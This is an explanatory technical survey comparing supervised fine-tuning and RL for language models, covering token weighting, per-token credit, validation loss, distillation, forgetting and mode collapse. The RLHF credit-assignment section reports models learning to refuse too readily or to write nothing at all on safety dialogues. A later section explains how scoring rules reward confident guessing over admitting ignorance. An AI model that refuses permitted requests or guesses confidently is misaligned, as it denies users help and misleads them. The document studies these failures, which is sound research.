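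Marking a span as an error still doesn't show which of its tokens are wrong. Suppose an annotator marks "capital of Canada", and the model had given the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Applied to each token, the unlikelihood loss pushes each logit down by the token's own probability, so it pushes "capital" and "of" down three times as hard as "Canada". The method instead applies the loss to the probability of the whole span, here $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.243$. The downward pushes become 0.03, 0.03 and 0.22, so most of the correction falls on "Canada". This targets the error only when the wrong word is also the one the model was least sure of.

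Marks suit errors that occur at a specific place in the response. Chen and colleagues list names, numbers, key nouns and verbs, and logical operators as the tokens that carry most of the meaning, and note that a wrong fact or negation can change a sentence drastically. They say people usually judge larger units, asking whether a claim is correct, whether the response follows the instruction, or whether a refusal was appropriate.

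Some faults can't be traced to particular words. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain no wrong word. If two paragraphs contradict each other, an annotator could mark either one. A story that drags, or advice that puts the urgent step last, may be made up entirely of good sentences. Even a simple factual error can spread. If a response wrongly names Lyon, the phrase "on the Rhône" correctly describes Lyon but is still part of the wrong answer. The proposal by nostalgebraist therefore works well for invented facts, the example that opened the case against SFT, but much of what people value in open-ended writing still has to be judged from the whole response.

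### Guessing importance during supervised fine-tuning

Marking is laborious, and most researchers have looked for a substitute that a program can compute. They keep the reference and multiply each token's loss by a weight:

$$L_w = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey many choices of $w_t$, some of which conflict. Some methods keep the tokens with the highest loss, while ProFit keeps only those to which the model assigns a high probability. SFTKey instead uses knowledge of the task, training only on the final answer of a mathematics solution and not on the worked reasoning. This approach doesn't carry over to essays because they have no separate final answer.

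Most rules rely on the model's predictions:

- **Probability.** Dynamic fine-tuning, the rule from Wu and colleagues that multiplies each token's loss by its probability, belongs here. So does ProFit, which drops every token below a threshold.
- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a position. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) gives more weight to positions where the spread is wide.
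- **Both.** Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, propose RankTuner, which compares the reference token's rank among the model's candidates with the rank that a token drawn from the model would have on average. A token that ranks worse than this expected rank gets more weight.
- **A pretrained prior.** Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, compute the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. PriFT-prob uses the frozen copy's probability for the token. PriFT-mass keeps a token if it and the tokens no more likely than it hold at least half of the probability.

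*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026) weights each token's loss using word counts rather than the model's predictions. TF-IDF, a formula from document search, gives a high weight to a token that is frequent in one text and rare in others. The counts come from the last 16 small batches of training data.

The rules give very different results for the Paris sentence. The table is based on three assumptions: ProFit's threshold is 0.5, "large" ranks third among the five equally likely adjectives, and "Paris" occurs in 1 of the last 128 training texts and "large" in 20. Some methods rescale their weights, so only the ratio within a row is meaningful.

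| Rule | Weight on "Paris" | Weight on "large" | Push on "Paris" | Push on "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning, PriFT-prob (first step) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ProFit | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| EAFT | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| RankTuner | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| PriFT-mass | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| TF-IDF | 5.17 | 2.82 | 1.03 | 2.25 |

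ProFit looks ideal here only because the model already gives the right city the highest probability. If the model gave "Lyon" 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2, ProFit would drop "Paris" and leave the error uncorrected. Dynamic fine-tuning would give "Paris" a weight of 0.2, the same as it gave the adjective. RankTuner would give "Paris" 1.19 and the adjective 1.00, because a probability of 0.2 is low when another token has 0.8 but ordinary when five tokens are equally likely. The approximation it uses in training widens the gap. TF-IDF gives "Paris" a high weight because the word is rare, and would do the same for "Lyon" if the reference wrongly contained it.

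An experiment in *PriFT* shows that a model's confidence in a token is an unreliable sign of the token's importance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Plain SFT raised average accuracy from 31.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the half of the tokens to which the frozen model assigned the highest probability gave 30.6%, worse than no training. Training on only the least probable half gave 35.7%, because in this subject the improbable tokens contained what the model had yet to learn.

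Favouring probable tokens helps on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 100,000 worked solutions, averaged 23.5% over five benchmarks after SFT, 35.9% after dynamic fine-tuning and 40.7% after PriFT-mass. EAFT scored 23.1%, no better than SFT.

The source of the weights matters as much as the rule. When the weights come from the model being trained, a token that starts out probable gets a larger weight, which makes it more probable and raises its weight again. Wang and colleagues found that this loop pushed the probabilities of favoured tokens toward one and those of the least favoured toward zero. The loop also narrows the range of solutions. Before training, the Qwen model solved 64.1% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Dynamic fine-tuning reduced this to 53.9%, though single attempts succeeded more often. PriFT-prob, which applies the same formula with frozen probabilities,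 raised it to 68.6%. The loop would be a more serious fault in open-ended writing, where variety is often part of the quality.

Yu, Wei and colleagues tested whether the rules would rank worthless tokens as unimportant. They inserted noise into training texts and looked at the 10% of tokens that each rule ranked as most important. An entropy-based rule placed 55% of the noise tokens in this group, a probability-based rule 40% and RankTuner 26%. A random ranking would have placed 10% there, so all three rules did worse than chance.

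RankTuner scores well in mathematics but is not always the best. For mathematics training, it also multiplies each token's weight by the token's probability. Trained on 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.3% on single attempts with RankTuner and 23.4% with SFT. TALR, a simpler probability-based rule with a minimum weight, averaged 37.5%. When given 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 63.3% of problems at least once with RankTuner and 59.9% with TALR.

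TF-IDF weighting is the only one of these methods with results on summaries, and it was intended to reduce copying from the training data. Li, Larson and Leach planted 100 passages in that data, ten copies of each, and then prompted the models with the openings. In TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the longest copied stretch averaged 8.3 tokens after full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and 3.5 with TF-IDF weighting. Across five models trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, the average reduction was 14%. The summaries' ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, changed by at most about half a point. ROUGE does not measure factual accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether heavier weights on rare words make summaries more accurate.

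*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that none of these rules can make a reference token less likely. Each rule multiplies the token's gradient by $w_t$, which is never negative, so the model can learn the token faster, more slowly or not at all. If a reference wrongly contains "Lyon", the best any of these rules can do is give it zero weight. Li, He and colleagues limit the claim to the direct effect of one token's loss, since tokens share parameters and training on one can affect others.

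Their alternative, SCALE, runs after ordinary SFT and adjusts how strongly the model applies what it learned. It freezes the original model and SFT's changes to it, then trains small gates that multiply those changes. A gate of 1 leaves a change as it was, 0 cancels it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 amplifies it. Training adjusts the gates to make the model's predictions less spread out. The reference still supplies the text before each prediction, but this training does not reward matching its next token.

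In the Paris sentence, reducing entropy directly would push "Paris" up by 0.22 and leave five equally likely adjectives unchanged, much as the reward did. But if the model favoured "Lyon", the same rule would push "Lyon" up. Li, He and colleagues say that the method strengthens helpful changes when the model already leans toward the right answer, and harmful ones when it does not.

With SCALE, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6% on mathematics, compared with 37.5% for dynamic fine-tuning and 21.9% for ordinary SFT with LoRA. The SCALE figure comes from the best of 42 settings for the gates' range, chosen using the test benchmarks, so it overstates what a developer could expect without seeing the test. The mathematics results also don't show whether the gates would detect errors that matter to readers of advice or fiction.

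### Dividing the reward within a response

RL researchers have also addressed the problem, by giving different parts of a sampled response different credit. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the usual scoring model with one that generates text. They train it on preference comparisons to turn the rejected response into the preferred one and to copy the preferred response unchanged. It then generates its own version of each response the policy produces. Tokens in the policy's response receive +1 until the two versions first differ. After that, a token receives −1 if the reward model would have generated a different token at that point and 0 if it would have generated the same one.

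These scores identify specific tokens, as nostalgebraist wanted, but do not weight them by importance. If the policy writes "Lyon, a large city" and the reward model would have written "Paris, a big city", then "Lyon" and "large" each receive −1. This reintroduces a form of equal token weighting into RL, though the reference now adapts to what the policy wrote.

The method still did well when Zhou and colleagues used it to train a 2-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model on safety dialogue, dialogue summaries and Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The token-scored version won 76.9% of comparisons on average against PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, with an ordinary reward model. A version that gave each response only the sum of its token scores won 73.5% against the same opponent, so most of the gain came from a better reward model rather than from assigning credit to individual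 tokens.

Finer-grained credit made a clearer difference in the safety dialogues, where ordinary RLHF taught the models to refuse too readily. The 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from −2.65 before RL to −12.23 with ordinary PPO, −8.22 with the summed score and −4.03 with token scores. A single low score for a harmful answer does not show which part to change, and the model can easily avoid such scores by refusing altogether. When the token scores were only negative, with no +1 scores, the smaller model wrote nothing 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86%.

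Other methods keep the ordinary reward model and divide its single score among the tokens. The division is a guess about which tokens earned the score and adds no new human judgment. If the guess gives nine-tenths of the credit to "Paris" and one-tenth to "large", the average push on "Paris" drops only from 0.16 to 0.144, while the noise on "large" drops from 0.16 to 0.016, which makes learning much faster. If the shares are reversed, the useful push is only 0.016, too small to stand out from the noise of 0.144.

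Chen and colleagues conclude that credit should go first to sentences, since people tend to judge at that level. Their method, S2T-RLHF, replaces each sentence in turn with variants and records how the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence, then divides the reward with a bargaining formula from game theory so that no contributing sentence gets too little. A small network then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares always add up to the original reward.

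Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results. S2T-RLHF won 53.0% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied the rest. It won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against a version with only the sentence step, but its lead over a version with only the token step was smaller, at 48.6% to 41.6%. Token credit evidently contributed to the final quality. However, when they raised the learning rate, the token-only version was more prone to instability early in training, while the sentence-only version stayed comparatively steady.

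## Whole-response quality and training on the model's own output

Consistency, coverage, suitable length and following an instruction throughout are properties of the whole response rather than of individual tokens. A model can fail at any of them while predicting almost every token well.

### Why a low token loss does not secure it

Suppose a 1,000-token story sets the heroine's home in Bergen, and the ending names the city again. One model gives "Bergen" a probability near 1 at that point. Another splits the probability equally between "Bergen" and "Oslo". The second model's loss on that token is 0.693, which raises its average loss per token by only 0.0007, yet half the endings it writes would contradict the opening. Differences this small go unnoticed in practice. When comparing training settings, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026)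 grouped together all learning rates whose loss was within 0.01 of the best, a margin about 14 times as large as the difference here.

Small risks also compound over a response. If an instruction forbids any mention of prices, and the model has a 0.1% chance of breaking it at each of 1,000 positions, only 37% of responses comply, even though those risks add an average loss of about 0.001 per token. Small errors can also change a response's length, because it depends on when the model produces a single end marker.

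Models trained only to predict the next token already write long, coherent text. Their loss rewards coherence because it equals the negative log-probability of the whole response. A model that matched its human writers' probabilities at every position would contradict itself exactly as often as they do. In the story, SFT pushes the second model toward "Bergen", and with enough data and capacity this can be enough. But when either is limited, the loss gives the one token that decides whether the story makes sense no more weight than any other. A model that imitates its references perfectly will also ramble or omit the main point if they do.

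### Validation loss and human ratings

Further training can improve an SFT model's responses even after its validation loss, the SFT loss on responses not used in training, starts to rise. Developers usually monitor this loss, and the textbook advice is to stop when it rises because the model is overfitting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the validation loss of the SFT models for OpenAI's InstructGPT worsened after one epoch, or one pass through the data. Further epochs still improved both the reward-model scores and the human preference ratings. The team trained for 16 epochs and chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

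O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, saw the same divergence on newer models. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on four customer tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. In every configuration, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. But scores from an AI judge held steady or improved up to eight epochs. The judge was not independent of the data, because the developers had refined each training response until it passed the same evaluation.

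An experiment with extreme overfitting helps explain the divergence. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues trained models for 20 epochs on only 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was close to zero. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's perplexity on unseen text (the exponential of the average token loss) rose from 13 to 103. People compared the model's continuations of short openings with the human originals. For 256-token texts, they rated the model's version at least as good in 25.6% of cases before this training and 42.9% after it.

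Both figures come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With greedy decoding, the original model often got stuck in loops. In one sample it kept repeating a sentence about a cricketer's first-class matches. Each repetition was a likely continuation, but the text as a whole was useless. Random sampling alone raised the original model's rating to 38.5%, so much of the improvement came from avoiding these loops.

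The loss rose because the model put more probability on its top candidate, an average of 74% compared with 48% before. If a model gives 90% to one good adjective and 1% to another, the loss on that word is 4.6 whenever the human writer used the second. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts one writer's words, so it can rise even when a reader would think the model's own words are good.

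Ending a response is a simpler case of whole-response quality. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on long worked solutions, holding the number of updates fixed. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17% on mathematics and science questions. Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%, even though validation loss kept rising with repetition. Models trained for one pass finished 24% of their responses within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. An unfinished response gives no final answer, so part of the accuracy gain came from learning to finish.

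Validation loss is still useful within limits. When O'Neill and colleagues fixed the model, dataset and fine-tuning method and varied only the learning rate and batch size, lower loss correlated with higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Loss was misleading for choosing the number of epochs and for comparing model families. Untuned Llama models predicted the reference text better than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but the judge scored them lower.

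### Exposure bias and MIXER

A model continues reference text in training but its own text in use. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors would accumulate as a model moved further from the text it had trained on.

An existing remedy, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), sometimes replaces the preceding reference word with the model's own prediction but keeps the reference's next word as the target, so the target may not fit the words before it. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD teaches it to write "walk" again.

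Ranzato and colleagues wanted to score what the model had actually written. Their algorithm, MIXER, introduces RL gradually:

1. Train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss for several epochs.
2. Keep that loss for all but the last two or three words of each sequence. Let the model write those words itself, score the finished sequence, and update them with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.
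3. After more epochs, hand over another two or three words. Repeat until the model writes the whole sequence.

The gradual switch from cross-entropy to REINFORCE was essential. REINFORCE did not converge in a reasonable time when it started from a random policy, because a random model almost never writes anything worth reinforcing. Adding the cross-entropy loss without the gradual schedule did not fix this.

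| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

DAD changes the text the model continues during training, while MIXER also changes how the output is scored. DAD achieved most of MIXER's gain in translation, about a quarter of it in captioning and none in headline writing. Exposure to the model's own words therefore does not explain all of MIXER's gain, although DAD is an imperfect test of this because its targets are misaligned.

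Some of the gain also came from training on the same metric used for evaluation. On headlines, a model trained with ROUGE as its reward scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the cross-entropy model and 9.32 for a model trained with BLEU as its reward. The outputs were short, at most 15 words for headlines and captions and 25 for translations, so errors had little room to accumulate.

### Can a language model recover from its mistakes?

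The usual argument for training a model on its own behaviour comes from control problems. A self-driving car trained only on perfect driving has not learned what to do when it drifts toward the kerb. If it trains on its own driving, it encounters the drift and learns to steer back.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this applies to language models. A model can only add tokens, so a false claim stays in the response once it is written. Unless the model has some way to backtrack, learning to recover does not obviously explain why RL helps.

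The doubt is strongest where a single slip spoils the response, as with an invented fact in a short summary. Later text can repair other slips, as when the model writes "I took a walk" and then adds "a long one". A model that works through a problem before answering can also abandon a mistaken step, provided the final answer leaves it out. Training a model on its own output can also make the first slip less likely, and that benefit doesn't depend on recovery.

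### Imitating answers the model does not know

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates an argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI about using SFT to train a model to answer factual questions from memory. If the model has already learned the fact, training on the correct answer teaches it to draw on what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the knowledge. Developers cannot easily avoid such examples because they do not know which facts the model has learned. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, also attributed the problem to human demonstrators who may have knowledge the model lacks.

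In RL, the model answers from its own knowledge, and made-up answers usually score badly. Goldberg concluded that knowledge-seeking questions require RL.

Readers objected to both halves of the argument. One pointed out that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can teach it the missing fact, much as pretraining does. Experiments by Wu and colleagues offer some support, since ordinary SFT raised their model's accuracy on factual queries. But accuracy alone does not show whether the model made up an answer or admitted ignorance when it failed to answer correctly.

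Another reader cited InstructGPT, whose SFT models made things up less often than its RL models. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. The comparison does not test Goldberg's claim, because Ouyang and colleagues counted fabrications on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come entirely from the supplied text. Goldberg considers SFT very effective for those tasks.

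*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How* (2024) tests the mechanism more directly. In its experiments, models' made-up answers tended to resemble the responses in training examples that went beyond the models' knowledge. This supports the diagnosis but weakens the conclusion that only RL can help. If unfamiliar examples shape the errors, a developer could ask the model each question before training and use "I don't know" as the training response for the questions it fails.

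RL does not automatically solve the problem either. The same study found that a reward model's hallucinations can seriously undermine RL for factual accuracy. Reward models designed to control these errors gave better results on biographies and book and film plots.

The scoring rule also affects whether a model learns to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so RL would teach the model to guess. In a talk on the same work, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) proposes giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. With a penalty of −1, guessing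 has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. Goldberg suggests a similar reward but points out that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so some SFT on such answers may have to come first.

### On-policy distillation

SFT and RLHF differ both in who writes the training text and in how finely training scores it, but developers can combine these two choices in other ways:

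| | Feedback on each token | One score per response |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a dataset | SFT | SFT with each response weighted by its grade |
| Text from the model itself | On-policy distillation | RLHF |

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a stronger model. In the on-policy version, the student writes a response and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token, given the student's text so far. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting reward for each token:

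$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose the student gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2 as the capital of France, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The student gets a reward of +0.20 for writing "Paris" and −2.30 for writing "Lyon". The next word gets zero if both models give it the same probability. A single sample can therefore identify the wrong word, whereas a whole-response reward has to be averaged over many samples to do so. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with this precision and with reducing the compounding errors that come from imitating text the student didn't write.

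By the product rule, the token rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole response. The average of this sum over the student's responses is the negative KL divergence from student to teacher, so the student does best by matching the teacher exactly. Token-level feedback can therefore capture some qualities of the whole response. For example, if a summary stops before the main point, the teacher is likely to give the end marker a low probability. But the student also learns the teacher's habits and isn't rewarded for writing something better than the teacher would.

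Implementations differ in how many tokens they compare at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring only the token that the student generated as the most common variant and the one that needs the least compute. Others compare the whole vocabulary or a subset. The experiments in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) use the student's 16 most probable tokens. Training then doesn't directly raise the probability of a good token outside that set, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. The paper's subtitle attributes the failures to "Vanishing Learning Signals". One possible cause is that the formula gives zero reward wherever student and teacher agree, even if both are wrong.

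The updates are also very uneven across tokens. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a common form of the loss, half the squared log-ratio. The size of its gradient on the logits is the absolute log-ratio times $2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the token. In the example, this gives 3.7 for "Lyon" and 0.08 for "Paris". Amplifying this unevenness improved two sizes of Qwen3 student on several mathematics measures, with no clear decline on a selection of other tests. The gains were in mathematics, so it is unclear how well the method teaches what readers value in advice or fiction.

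Distillation can also use several teachers, with each prompt sent to the one that specialises in its subject. Recent training recipes end by combining several specialists into a single model, and multi-teacher distillation is one way to do this.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can damage abilities it already had. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, the instruction-following test. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78 before tuning. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Eight epochs of training on any one of the four customer tasks lowered the average score on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44.

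A common view is that RL does less of this damage. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* has the phrase "Why SFT Forgets" in its title. The earlier example with three answers suggests a reason. The model started with probabilities of 0.6 for the poor answer A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, where B and C were equally good. SFT on C, run to completion, gives C all the probability, at a KL divergence of 2.30 from the starting policy. RL only has to eliminate A. The nearest policy that does so keeps B and C in their original proportion, at a divergence of 0.92. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives B a larger share than that, but even if B gets all the probability, the divergence is only 1.20. RL reinforces good answers the model already tends to give, so it can usually reach a high reward with a smaller change. The KL penalty in RLHF limits the change further.

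The divergence here covers only the prompts used in training. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update that changes its responses to these prompts slightly can still change its responses to others a lot. Ouyang and colleagues found that during RLHF their models became worse than the original GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without making people like the responses less.

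How SFT is run matters as well as where its text comes from. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a small dataset caused no more forgetting than one pass over a large one with the same number of updates. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced the standard optimiser, AdamW, with the newer Muon, the average IFEval score was 0.09 higher at about the same task quality. In a single run on the support task, the model scored 0.39 on IFEval after eight epochs with a gradually lowered learning rate, compared with 0.15 with a constant one.

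## Prompts with many acceptable answers

In the earlier example, with a poor answer A and two equally good answers B and C, SFT on C made B less likely. Goldberg calls the general objection the diversity argument. People can convey the same message in many ways, yet SFT penalises even slight departures from the demonstrator's text. It may also train the model on a phrasing that is hard to learn when the model can already produce an equally valid one.

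Goldberg finds the argument intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice and RL is difficult to run.

### What many references teach

SFT works better than the objection suggests because it averages over many references. Suppose ten people answer the same prompt, and one writes A, five write B and four write C. Each reference pushes its own answer up and the others down. The average push on an answer is the fraction of people who wrote it minus the probability the model gives it, so the pushes balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.1, B 0.5 and C 0.4.

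Real datasets usually have one reference per prompt, so a model has to learn the variety from the references for similar prompts. If half the people who give advice open with a question and half with a recommendation, and the prompt doesn't indicate which kind of writer produced the reference, the model minimises its loss by giving each opening a probability of one half. The model will not reproduce this variety if it makes so many passes over the data that it memorises which opening belongs to which prompt, or if all the references come from one source whose responses vary little.

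The model learns the poor answers along with the good ones. In the example, it keeps writing A a tenth of the time because one writer in ten did, and its expected reward levels off at 0.92.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Write $p$ for the distribution of responses that people give. The average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

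The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the writers, so SFT minimises the divergence, which in this direction is called forward KL. The sum averages over people's responses. If people often give an answer that the model almost never writes, the ratio is huge and the divergence is large.

Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p)$, averages over the model's responses instead. An answer the model never writes adds nothing to the divergence, however common that answer is in $p$. Reverse KL is high when the model often writes answers that are rare in $p$. The table compares two models with a target that assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49 to A, B and C.

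| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Narrow: 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The broad model is much closer to the target when measured by forward KL, even though a third of its answers are poor. The narrow model almost never gives one of the good answers, yet it is slightly closer to the target by reverse KL.

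Textbooks summarise this by calling forward KL "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking". In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that these labels apply to models too simple to match the target. Both divergences are zero when the model equals the target, so minimising either one leads a flexible enough model to the same distribution. The choice of target distribution can then matter more than the direction of the KL.

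### The optimum of regularised reinforcement learning

RL with a KL penalty also has a target distribution. For one prompt, and with $\pi_0$ as the starting policy, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a distribution, and the objective becomes

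$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, which is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

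In the example, the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rewards are 0.2, 1 and 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the reward multiplies A's probability by $e^1$ and those of B and C by $e^5$. After rescaling, the optimum is about 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24. The poor answer has nearly gone, but B is still three times as likely as C, as it was at the start. In general,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

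If two good answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and $\beta$ drops out, so no setting of the penalty will make this objective favour the one that the model rarely wrote.

If the rewards differ even slightly, the odds depend heavily on $\beta$. If C scores 0.95 instead of 1, the odds of B over C are about 3.9 to 1 with $\beta = 0.2$, but about 37 to 1 with $\beta = 0.02$. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the better-scoring one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores for two good pieces of advice can easily differ by 0.1 for no reason a reader would recognise.

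These mathematical results about a perfectly trained policy imply that a reward allows the policy to give many answers but does not require it to. Without a penalty, a policy that always writes B, one that always writes C and one that alternates between them all have an expected reward of 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one answer, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that such a preference will persist, but that the other answer will disappear only if it was already very rare.

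### How training can narrow the answers further

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each answer has its own logit and training follows the average policy gradient exactly, without a penalty. Then for two answers $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

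As in the first update of the example, the more likely of two equally good answers gains probability faster, so its lead keeps growing. The odds of B over C start at 3 to 1 and, according to the equation, reach 24 to 1 by the time A has fallen to 1%. C rises from 10% to about 12% and then falls to 4%, even though every sample of it received the full reward.

Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential and inevitable. It is slower when rewards are equal, because the advantages of B and C shrink toward zero as A disappears, so the odds in the example keep growing but ever more slowly. They also write that KL regularisation does not affect the equation. But a KL penalty does change the objective, and the optimum of the new objective restores the odds of 3 to 1. A weak penalty may have little effect before training ends.

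*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are either 1 or 0. As the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting policy with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up, which keeps all the variety among the right ones. A real language model usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, so training has to choose among approximations. In one toy example, three of five answers are right. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost as the ideal policy would. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of its probability. Under the paper's formula, the second scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.06. A developer who weakens the penalty to gain accuracy can therefore get a narrow policy, even though the optimal one is broad.

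### Measurements of lost variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first systematic comparison of output diversity after SFT and after RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much less varied after RLHF, measured by the range of short word sequences and by similarity in meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

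Summaries of different posts also became more alike after RLHF, though the effect was much smaller. To test whether the reward model caused this, the team tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, those summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT output on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the drop in variety.

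With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF produced better responses than SFT on Reddit posts, news articles unlike the training data, and general instructions. Its advantage held up best on multi-step instructions, the test furthest from the training data. The team found no meaningful difference in diversity between the two methods on instructions, but suspected that its measures, designed for short texts, could not detect one in long answers.

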